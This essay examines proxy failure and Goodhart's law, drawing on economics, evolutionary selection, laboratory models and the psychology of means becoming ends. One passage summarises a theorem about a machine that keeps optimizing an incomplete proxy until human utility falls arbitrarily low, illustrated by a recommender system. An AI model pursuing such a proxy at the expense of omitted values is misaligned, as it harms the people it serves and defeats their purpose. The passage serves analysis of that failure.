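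A proxy under pressure doesn't always fail. Some proxies are hard to raise without also advancing the goal. Others inflate but stay informative, as when every teacher marks more generously and the best pupils still get the best marks. A regulator may also notice the problem and respond. Drug companies have repeatedly found ways around the rules on medicines, and governments have repeatedly rewritten those rules, yet medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a cure-all. A firm whose internal measures stray too far from profit may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to fix them. John and colleagues expect the worst failures in institutions that face no such check.

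### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind needs a second party.

The regressional kind comes from choosing by an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

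An example shows how much value this can lose. A foundation has to choose one of 100 proposals, and it gives each a score equal to the proposal's true value plus a random error. Values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 true values is 2.51 on average, which is what the foundation would get if it could see them.

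The foundation can see only the scores. Their variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the highest score averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Because value and error vary equally, each makes up half of any given score on average. The winning proposal therefore has an expected value of only 1.77. The same calculation works for other numbers of proposals:

| Proposals | Average winning score | Expected value of the winner | Expected value if value were visible |
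|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The foundation has no rival, and no applicant has tried to fool it. It does much better than it would by choosing at random, which would give an expected value of 0. But the gap between the winning proposal's score and its value grows with the number of proposals. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it, which here means halving every score. That would give the foundation an accurate expectation of the winner's value, but it wouldn't change the ranking, so the foundation would choose the same proposal and still get 1.77.

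More searching keeps helping in this example because very large errors are so rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

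Suppose the foundation's scores are exact, except that one in every 1,000 contains a typing error that adds an enormous random amount. With ten proposals, the foundation will almost never see such an error, and the winner's expected value is about 1.52. With 10,000 proposals, about ten scores will contain one. The proposal with the largest error wins, and its expected value is about 0, no better than a random pick. If the errors came from applicants who lied, and liars tended to have bad projects, searching so widely would be worse than picking at random.

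Extremal failure happens when optimization leads to conditions in which the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design range. Someone who has learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a severe storm.

In causal failure, acting on the proxy changes its relationship with the goal. A planner might put windmills wherever the wind has been strongest, but many windmills in one place slow the wind down. This can happen even if the planner perfectly understood the relationship as it was before the windmills were built.

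Adversarial failure involves someone with other aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite, with some caution, a story from colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The rat farms of Hanoi are another example.

### When a measure leaves something out

A proxy can also fail because it covers only part of what matters, even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose a nurse on a ten-hour shift spends *a* hours getting patients seen on time and *b* hours helping them eat and wash. The hospital measures only the first task. The total benefit to patients is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before.

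An even split gives a benefit of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the hospital pays only for punctuality and the nurse cares only about pay, all ten hours go to punctuality and the benefit is √10 ≈ 3.16. The measured part rises from 2.24 to 3.16, a 41% improvement on the hospital's chart, but the total benefit to patients falls by 29%. The nurse would have to spend 20 hours on punctuality alone to bring the benefit back to 4.47.

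Most nurses also care about their patients, which helps if the bonus is small. Suppose the nurse values each unit of total benefit as much as the bonus for a unit of measured benefit. The nurse then spends eight hours on punctuality and two on care, for a total benefit of 4.24, close to the best possible. If the bonus counts nine times as much, the nurse spends about six minutes on care and the total drops to 3.46.

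The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the general result in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker who dislikes risk divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay only for imperfect signals of what the worker did. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, paying more for one draws effort away from the others. The best bonus for a measured task is therefore smaller when the competing tasks are harder to measure. If an important task can't be measured at all, and the worker will do some of it for no extra pay, a fixed wage may be the best contract, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly. This may be one reason fixed wages are so common.

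The nurse has no rival, and an agreement with the hospital would not solve the problem, because the hospital lacks information about care. They could agree on an even split, but the hospital would have to know whether the nurse kept to it. If the hospital could see that for free, it could reward care directly and would not need the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a harsher result about a machine that optimizes without stopping. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the machine's proxy mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The theorem on omitted attributes rests on these assumptions:

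- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one thing means less of another.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, and the machine eventually pushes it as high as resources allow.
- For every level of utility *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

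However low a level of utility we choose, the machine will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all possible states with utility of at least *u*. Compactness guarantees that this state exists. The machine can still raise the proxy from there by moving a little from an omitted attribute to a mentioned one, because the low floor guarantees that there is something left to take. So the states with the highest proxy values all have utility below *u*, and the machine moves toward them.

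Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, so the early results look good. Then utility falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1.

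The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorem guarantees disaster only if the omitted attributes can get that bad and the optimizer keeps going. Most organizations run out of energy or ideas long before that point. Some omitted attributes also improve along with the measured ones, which the model rules out once resources are fully used. The guarantee also fails if the machine can leave the omitted attributes as they were, or if the person can switch the machine off or change the proxy in time.

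Still, people often leave things out of proxies. In another of the commentaries, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how scientists came to judge animal welfare by signs of stress, such as hormone levels. The scientists wanted respect for their young field, and hormones seemed more objective than feelings. Browning and Veit think this is partly why researchers took so long to ask whether animals were enjoying anything.

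### Evidence from schools and hospitals

From 1996, a Chicago public school with low reading scores could go on probation and might eventually close, and pupils in certain grades had to reach a minimum test score to move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who had tampered with the tests, using the answers of pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where the answer sheets contained unlikely patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils.

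They estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened. In 2002 the school system let them test their method by retesting about 120 classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they suspected but held up well in the comparison classrooms.

This is strong evidence that rewarding a proxy can corrupt it. The schools on probation had fallen short of a fixed standard, so their teachers did not need to beat anyone. But the method catches only blatant cheating, not a teacher who dropped science to drill reading, so the 4 to 5% figure is a poor measure of how far the scores had drifted from learning overall. The figure also doesn't show that pupils learned less than they would have without the policy, since other teachers may have responded by teaching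 better.

English hospitals provide the best-known evidence on the other side. From about 2000 the government set maximum waiting times, published each hospital's results and threatened the managers of hospitals that did badly. Critics called the policy "targets and terror". Scotland had much the same health service but didn't adopt the policy. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared the two countries in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, using changes in the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. They counted only the part of England's improvement that Scotland didn't share as an effect of the targets. The size of the effect differed between published and unpublished data, but in both, long waits fell in England relative to Scotland.

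Hospitals could have achieved this by neglecting work that had no target. A follow-up by Propper and colleagues, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), found little evidence that hospitals had moved effort away from less closely monitored work or that patients were leaving in worse health.

The two cases probably differ because of how each measure related to its goal. Patients want short waits for their own sake, so a hospital that really shortens them has already achieved part of the goal. A high reading score is valuable only as a sign that a child can read, and a teacher can raise the score by changing the child's answers without improving the child's reading. Nearly everyone in the health service also wanted to shorten long waits.

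But the English result is an average, and researchers can look for harm only in what somebody recorded. The targets may have helped most English patients and still contributed to the terrible care at Stafford.

### What the critics say

The psychologist Bruce Burns points out that people regularly use rough rules of thumb without the rules getting worse. For example, someone may judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy sometimes misleads, but it doesn't become less accurate with use, because memory has no goal that conflicts with accurate judgment. Burns concludes that proxies fail when the regulator and the agents want different things, and that the solution may be to align their goals rather than find a better proxy.

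He is right about Hanoi, where the residents wanted an income more than they wanted fewer rats. But conflicting goals didn't cause the other two problems. The foundation in the earlier example lost out to measurement error in assessing proposals, and the planner's windmills slowed the wind. Shared goals would remove the reason to cheat but leave these other problems in place.

José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thinks the goal itself is often the problem. Nobody can reduce justice or safety to a single number, so he sees little point in calling a particular number a failure. In his view, the real mistake in Hanoi was trying to build an ideal France in a tropical climate, with sewers that suited rats perfectly. Institutions can also use bad proxies for centuries, as long as people maintain an illusion of success.

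Braganza and colleagues accept that some goals should be abandoned, but reply that an imperfect measure of justice can still help people get closer to justice, which seems right. The point about illusions is harder to dismiss, because it means an institution's survival is poor evidence that its measures work.

Other critics ask who decides what the goal is. A peacock's tail may not indicate his health, but if peahens like long tails, a peahen who chooses a long-tailed mate will have attractive sons. If that is the goal, the tail has not failed as a proxy. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how much of the surrounding system one considers. Braganza and colleagues largely agree, and say that a claim of proxy failure always assumes a particular regulator, goal and agent.

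This makes the theory hard to pin down in biology, where one can often find some goal that the proxy still serves. It is less of a problem for people and organizations, because one can ask which goal guided their decisions before they adopted the proxy. The officials in Hanoi had set out to reduce the number of rats, so the rat farms were a failure for them from any perspective.

Several commentaries described proxies that had been poor from the start. In response, Braganza and colleagues drew a distinction missing from their original article. A proxy fails in the "open" sense if it never captured the goal well, for reasons unrelated to anyone pursuing it, and in the "closed" sense if pursuing it made it a worse measure of the goal. The two failures can require opposite responses. If a hospital's target has helped a little but covers only a few departments, extending it may do more good.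 If staff have learned to meet the target without helping patients, putting more pressure on them to meet it will make things worse. The correlation between the proxy and the goal can be weak in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether it was stronger before the rewards began.

The biologist David Haig argues that relying more on judgment, as Muller recommends, makes an assessment harder to game but gives assessors more room to abuse it. Haig's students press him for detailed marking criteria, which make it easier for them to work to the criteria instead of doing excellent work. But a teacher who marks by private impression can be biased or corrupt, and nobody can check. Administrators at Haig's university make matters worse by judging teachers on student evaluations, which depend partly on the grades the teachers give. Teachers and students then trade good grades for good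 evaluations, an agreement that both sides keep and that makes both measures less informative.

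## How selection among the parts of one whole works

The rat catchers of Hanoi and the cheating teachers of Chicago changed their behavior once somebody tied rewards to a measure. An organization can also drift from its purpose without anyone in it changing their behavior, because some parts grow faster than others.

Suppose a charity splits its budget equally between two kinds of unit. One kind seeks growth and expands by 10% in every budget round. The other keeps to the mission and stays the same size. After 20 rounds, the growth-seeking units have grown by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7, so they hold 6.7/7.7 of the budget, or about 87%. After 40 rounds they hold about 98%. This shift happens without any pressure from rival charities and without anyone in the charity changing their mind.

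Like the Spenders in the earlier example, the mission units haven't lost any money, but the growth-seekers probably now hold most of the senior posts and have most of the influence over what the charity does next. If the charity's total income couldn't grow, the same gap in growth rates would leave the mission units with about a quarter of their original funding.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price worked out an equation that describes any change of this kind. Call the trait of interest *z*. In the charity, *z* is 1 for a pound in the hands of a growth-seeking unit and 0 for any other pound. Call a pound's fitness *w*, the number of pounds it has become by the next round, which is 1.1 for growth-seekers and 1 for the rest. A bar marks an average, and Δ marks a change from one round to the next. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*,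 derives the result in a few lines of algebra:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average across all pounds of each pound's deviation from the average fitness multiplied by its deviation from the average trait. It represents selection, and it is positive if pounds with more of the trait multiply faster. The last term is an average that covers everything else, such as growth-seeking units that change how they behave.

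Now suppose there are several charities of equal size, and write *W* and *Z* for a charity's average fitness and average trait. If we apply the equation to whole charities, the covariance compares their averages, and the last term averages the changes inside them. Each of those changes obeys the same equation. If transmission is faithful, which here means that no unit changes its ways, only selection is left inside each charity, and we get

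*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[cov(*w*, *z*)]

where cov is the covariance within one charity. The left side is the change in the growth-seekers' share, multiplied by average fitness. Cov(*W*, *Z*) measures selection between charities, and is positive if those with more growth-seekers grow faster as wholes. E[cov(*w*, *z*)] measures selection within charities, and is positive if growth-seekers tend to outgrow the other units around them.

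With only one charity, its average is the overall average, so both deviations are zero. The between-group term is therefore zero however badly the charity serves its purpose. In the first round of the example, the within-group term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.05 gives a change of 0.024, so the growth-seekers' share of the budget rises from 50% to 52.4%.

A second charity can reverse the result. Suppose growth-seekers hold 20% of one charity's budget and 80% of another's. Donors prefer the first, so its mission units grow by 40% and its growth-seekers by 50%. In the second, mission units stay level and growth-seekers grow by 10%. The growth-seekers' share rises inside both charities, from 20% to 21% and from 80% to 81%. But their share of the combined budgets falls from 50% to 47%, because the charity with fewer of them grew much more. The within-group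 term is 0.016 and the between-group term is −0.051. If the charities merged and growth-seekers still grew ten points faster than everyone else, the negative term would vanish and their overall share would rise. A singleton would be like the merged charity, since there is no other world order that could outgrow it.

Cooperative microbes can spread in the same way. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes cooperators that do worse than the other microbes in their group but become more common overall if groups with more cooperators do well enough. According to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), the weight of selection between groups depends on how much of the total variation lies between them. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) concludes that a group will look designed for its own success only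 if there is little or no selection within it.

Critics of the Price equation, including the biologist Martin Nowak, call it a tautology that can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is true by definition, but he thinks it is useful for separating selection from everything else. However, *Beyond formal equivalence* points out that the equation's two terms don't by themselves show which level selection is acting at, because differences between groups can partly reflect selection among individuals.

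The critics are right that the equation can't predict what will happen to the charity until somebody says which of its units grow faster. But it shows that a single whole can't rely on selection between wholes to protect its purpose. The charity's head office could still cut the budgets of the units that seek growth, which would change the within-group term.

### Chromosomes and cells

The groups can also be living bodies. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) notes that one can repeat the expansion for any number of levels, down to the parts within an individual.

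A male mouse normally passes each of his two copies of a chromosome to half of his offspring. But some house mice carry a variant of part of chromosome 17 called the *t* haplotype. A male with one copy of the variant typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Many versions of the *t* haplotype also kill any embryo that inherits two copies.

In a simple model, a large population mates at random, male carriers pass the variant to 90% of their offspring, and female carriers pass it to the usual 50%. While the variant is rare, the number of carriers grows by about 40% per generation. The variant stops spreading when two-thirds of adults carry it, and by then it kills one embryo in five. It never helps a mouse survive. It spreads because it outcompetes the normal chromosome within each male carrier, and only the deaths of embryos hold it back.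 Wild populations usually have far fewer carriers than this, and biologists still debate why.

Cancer is selection among the cells of one body. Cells differ because of mutations, and daughter cells inherit them. Some mutations make a cell divide more often or survive longer. After 30 doublings a single cell has about a billion descendants, enough for a lump roughly a centimetre across. The tumour will usually die with the patient, but this doesn't slow its growth, because the cells that divide fastest become more common regardless of what happens later.

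Animals evolved strong defences against cancer because bodies that kept their cells under control left more offspring. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, yet only about one person in five ever develops the disease. This selection between bodies took many generations, and an organization that exists only once has not gone through anything like it.

### Desires that evolved

Selection also helps explain what animals want. An animal that finds a berry can't work out how eating it will affect the number of its descendants, but it can taste that the berry is bitter and spit it out. Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". They reject a bad action before natural selection can remove the animal that takes it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces the values of living things to such mechanisms.

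Human desires for food, sex and status probably evolved in a similar way. Our ancestors couldn't have pursued reproductive success directly, since nobody knew which actions would lead to more great-grandchildren. But those who wanted food, sex and respect tended to leave more descendants. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides therefore describe organisms as carrying out inherited adaptations rather than trying to maximize their reproductive success.

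The difference shows when conditions change. Contraception lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children, and most users don't feel they have missed the purpose of sex. If we treat natural selection as the regulator and these desires as its proxies, this looks like proxy failure.

But as with the taste for sugar, means have become ends here only in a qualified sense, because no ancestor had to want descendants and then forget about them. The charity's founders, by contrast, had a mission and could reasonably regret what happened to it.

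### Careless laboratories

The best-known model of this process in a human institution assumes that nobody cheats. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents how carefully it works. Careful work is slow, so in each time step a lab starts a new study with probability

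*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

A lab's power, *W*, is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis. Its chance of wrongly supporting a false one is

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

Labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes α equal to 5%. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. If no lab repeats earlier studies, these rules imply the following:

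| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positives among false hypotheses | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

Nearly all of the papers from the least careful lab in the table are wrong, and it publishes almost nine times as many as the most careful lab.

After each time step, the model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the best record starts a new lab, much as a successful professor's students later run their own labs. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes. No lab changes its own methods. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model 50 times for each setting, for a million steps each time. When effort could evolve, it fell and false discoveries increased. When they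 held effort fixed and let power evolve, labs ended up supporting every hypothesis they tested.

They then let labs replicate published studies, under conditions very favourable to careful work. Every replication was publishable and earned half as much credit as a new finding. When a finding failed to replicate, the lab that had published it lost 100 times the credit it had earned from that finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

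*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the model from its written description. The rebuild exposed a coding error that had stopped labs from using their own evolved replication rates. The corrected model reaches the same main result by a different path. Labs turn almost entirely to replication for a while because it is easy to publish, then abandon it once effort has fallen far enough for careless new research to be more rewarding.

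The labs in the model are rivals, because there are only 100 places and a new lab can open only when an old one closes. But the selection step requires no market and no contest that the labs know about. A single ministry that owned every lab could select among them using a list of publications. If it didn't limit the number of labs and expanded each one in proportion to its output, the careless labs' share would still grow, as the growth-seekers' share did in the charity.

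The failure of replication depends more on rivalry between labs. In a simplified version with only careful and careless labs, Smaldino and McElreath found that enough replication could make the careful labs more successful on average. But the few careless labs that escaped detection had the best records of all, so they win if the best of ten labs founds the next one. A funder that rewarded labs for the average results of their methods, rather than for coming first, might therefore get more out of replication.

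*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) adds a single funder to a similar model. In each round, ten labs apply for one grant. When the funder chose the lab with the most publications, false discoveries rose sharply. A pure lottery only delayed this, because universities in the model still hired by publication count. Giving grants to the most rigorous lab kept false discoveries low as long as grants were small. Even a lottery that excluded only labs with a false-positive rate above 30% often cut false discoveries by 60%. Both of these last two methods assume that the funder can observe rigour, which is hard in practice.

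Decline is also not inevitable if labs can improve in other ways. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models labs that can spend effort on theory to test hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In the model, this option led to better science even though labs still faced pressure to publish.

The evidence from real science is suggestive but thin. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure stayed flat despite decades of complaints. That fits the claim that careful methods don't spread, but not their model's prediction that methods get steadily worse.

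### Agents who care about the goal

One reason for the difference may be that scientists want to discover things, while the simulated labs have no goals. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) includes both selection and agents who value the goal.

We can represent an agent's work as an arrow whose length is the agent's effort and whose direction is its way of working. One axis represents the proxy and another the goal, with an angle γ between them. If γ is 0°, the proxy is perfect. If γ is 90°, work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and at larger angles it harms the goal. An agent with effort *e*, working at an angle θ from the proxy axis, produces *e* cos θ of the proxy and *e* cos(γ − θ) of the goal. When γ is 45°, ten units of effort aimed at the proxy produce 10 of the proxy and 7.1 of the goal, and aiming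 the same effort at the goal reverses these amounts.

The model usually has 100 agents, who differ in talent. In each round they adjust their effort to maximize their satisfaction, which comes partly from serving the goal (with weight *g*) and partly from how their proxy score compares with a threshold. Effort itself lowers satisfaction, but less for talented agents. The level of competition, *c*, is the fraction of agents who fall below the threshold. These losers risk removal, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen winner's way of working, usually to within a few degrees.

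Braganza first set γ to 45° and *g* to 0, so that agents cared only about their score. Over 100 rounds, their ways of working shifted towards the proxy, faster when competition was fiercer. The agents served the goal best when about 60% of them were losers. With less competition they didn't try as hard, and with more, many gave up.

He then set *g* to 1 and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. The agents shifted only partway towards the proxy. Those who went further found their work less satisfying, put in less effort, and so lost to agents who still cared about what they were doing. The level of competition affected how quickly the shift happened, but it stopped in about the same place each time. Braganza calls this outcome "lock-in", because the agents stay there even though they all value the goal and know how little they are doing for it. He notes that statistical power has stayed flat over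 time, which fits lock-in better than a complete collapse.

Further runs help to show which results need rivalry. When Braganza switched selection off, there was still a best level of competition, at about 70% losers, because agents compared themselves with each other. When he made satisfaction rise in a straight line with an agent's score, and let agents reproduce in proportion to it, the best level disappeared. But caring about the goal still stopped the shift towards the proxy at a similar point. The shift therefore doesn't depend on agents becoming discouraged by their rivals, though it needs high scorers to spread at the expense of low scorers, which one funder could arrange.

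When agents could choose how they worked as well as how hard, they settled almost immediately, at an angle about twice as far from pure pursuit of the proxy as when they could choose only their effort. So people who care about a goal may protect it better if they can decide how to do their jobs.

The risk of bankruptcy, which limits a firm's use of bad proxies, belongs to the between-group term of the Price equation. Braganza points out that academia as a whole, or a whole market economy, faces no such selection from outside.

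### Does culture copy well enough?

These models treat a lab's methods or a unit's priorities like genes. Critics of cultural evolution object that people don't copy ideas as faithfully as genes are copied. A growth-minded director may hire a successor who cares about the mission, departments merge and split, and students argue with their professors. If a trait changes every time it passes to someone new, selection has nothing stable to act on.

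Selection doesn't always need copying. The charity's units grew or stayed level without being copied. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes that Price distinguished selection from reproduction and heredity, and thought it could apply to collections of lifeless objects. Where copying matters, it only has to be more accurate than chance. Students, for example, pick up habits and statistical methods from the people who train them.

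The last term of the full Price equation also accounts for unfaithful copying, but the equation doesn't show that selection will outweigh it. Suppose that after every round, 1% of the growth-seekers' budget passes to people who care about the mission, and 1% of the mission budget passes to growth-seekers. Growth-seekers then eventually hold about 90% of the charity's budget. If the fraction is 5%, they hold 68%, and if it is 20%, they hold only 54%, hardly more than they started with.

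The objection is therefore strong where priorities are passed on inaccurately and growth gives only a small advantage, but much weaker where an organization's successful members train or choose their successors. Copying errors can also favor or hinder growth-seeking. It will spread faster than it would by selection alone if newcomers imitate whoever is doing best, and it may not spread at all if their training brings them back to the mission.

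## How a person's means become ends

Growth-seeking units can take over a charity without anyone in it changing what they care about. But people's values also change, as when the owner of the only shop in the street came to love the total in the accounts. These changes happen through learning, and philosophers described them long before anyone could study them in the brain.

### Mill's miser and Allport's sailor

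The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), compared money to a pile of shiny pebbles, because people at first want it only for what it buys. But money accompanies so many satisfactions that people come to associate it with them, and many end up wanting it for itself. Their desire to own it may even grow as their desires for everything it could buy fade. Mill thought that power and fame become ends in much the same way, though they also bring some pleasure directly.

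Mill also believed that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end, which is hard to reconcile with a love of money for its own sake. He answered that money becomes part of the miser's happiness, just as music is part of a music lover's. G. E. Moore, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought that Mill had plainly contradicted himself, because if people desire money in itself, pleasure isn't the only thing they desire.

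If Mill is right, the miser still has the same end as everyone else, happiness, but money has become part of it. Moore's view is that money has become a separate end, which the miser may pursue even at the expense of happiness. This seems to fit misers better, since people can go on wanting money after it has stopped making them happy. Mill would reply that the idea of money must still please them, but pursuing an idea that pleases them can still make them miserable.

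Mill separated desire from habit. People often keep doing something after they have stopped wanting it, sometimes against their own better judgment. So someone who goes on saving for no apparent purpose may believe the money will be useful later, may be saving out of habit, or may love money. Only the love of money is terminalization. One could test which it is by convincing the saver that the money will never buy anything again. Someone who wanted it for later would stop saving. Someone who saved out of habit might carry on for a while but wouldn't much mind losing the money, whereas someone who loved money would mind a great deal.

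In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) turned Mill's observation into a general theory. Freud and others had traced every adult motive back to a few drives that all people share. Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a student chooses a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject for life. Allport thought the same process produces the genius who can't stop working and the neurotic who can't shake off a phobia, even after learning how it began.

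Some of Allport's evidence came from animals. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. In one experiment, a researcher twice put an irritating liquid on rats' ears. A month after the start, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still scratching and cleaning themselves a great deal. Allport also cites factories where workers sped up for a bonus and kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

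Habit could explain all of these results, since a rat that scratches a healthy ear needn't value scratching. The banker would be better evidence of a new end, because he misses the sea when he is away from it, but Allport offers him as an illustration, not a documented case.

The psychologist William McDougall raised a good objection to theories like Allport's. If a skill can become a motive, the skills we practise most should motivate us most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the love of it. Allport answered that only unfinished skills can become motives. A small child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but loses interest once it is easy. Art, science and love can keep people interested for a lifetime, on Allport's account, because nobody ever completes them.

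If Allport is right, the means most likely to become ends are those that can never be finished. A bank balance can always be larger and a reputation can always be wider, which may partly explain why money and fame captivate so many people. But the theory doesn't fit Allport's example of the banker who still longs for his days as a sailor, since he isn't trying to perfect anything at sea. It also doesn't explain why few people come to love housework, which is never finished either.

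### How a cue acquires value

Allport named the change without really explaining how it happens. Modern theories of learning offer a mechanism for at least the first part of it. Suppose that a lever appears just before each delivery of food. Let *V* be the value that an animal has learned to attach to the lever, and *r* the value of the food. After each pairing, the animal updates *V* by the rule

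*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that came and the reward the animal expected. If *r* is 1, α is 0.1 and *V* starts at 0, then *V* is 0.1 after one pairing, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after 20. The lever's value can then act as a reward for whatever comes before the lever. In this way value can spread backwards along a chain, from a meal to the coin that buys it and then to the work that earns the coin.

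An animal that learns like this stores a single number for the lever, with no record of where the number came from. *Dissociating neural learning signals in human sign- and goal-trackers* (Schad et al., 2020) calls this number a cached value. Researchers call this kind of learning model-free. A model-based learner stores two separate facts, that the lever leads to food and that the food is worth *r*, and combines them when it decides what to do.

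The two kinds of learner behave alike until the food changes. If the animal learns away from the lever that the food now makes it sick, a model-based learner immediately stops valuing the lever. A model-free learner still values it at 0.88, and acts as if the lever mattered for its own sake, until pressing it brings a worse result than expected.

But the same rule makes borrowed value fade. If the lever appears another 20 times without any food, *V* falls from 0.88 to 0.11. So the rule explains how a means could gain value of its own, but not how the banker could miss the sea for decades. Allport noticed this difficulty himself, since a dog eventually stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food. Misers may be easier to explain because they never try to spend their savings, so they are never disappointed by money that fails to buy something, and its value to them doesn't fall.

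### Rats that work for a lever

Animals differ in how they respond to such a cue. When the lever appears, some rats, called sign-trackers, run to it and handle it, even though the food will arrive in a tray somewhere else whatever they do. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait.

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) used this difference to study dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. The experiment compared two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations to move around either more or less in an unfamiliar place. Rats from the more active line reliably become sign-trackers, and rats from the other line become goal-trackers. In each trial, a lever appeared for eight seconds and then food arrived. Ten rats from each line learned their different responses at about the same rate, so neither group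 was simply better at learning that the lever meant food.

The rats could then poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without any food. Trained rats from both lines did this more than rats that had seen the lever and the food at unrelated times. The training made a bigger difference to the sign-trackers, though this result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). Flagel and colleagues note that ordinary rats had behaved similarly in earlier work. So the sign-trackers had come to want the lever enough to work for it even when no food came with it.

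There were two main theories of dopamine's role here. One was that it carries the prediction error, from which the animal learns what to expect. The other was that it gives a cue "incentive salience", which makes the animal want the cue itself. The theories are hard to tell apart in most animals because a cue usually becomes predictive and attractive at the same time. But in goal-trackers, the lever predicts food without becoming very attractive.

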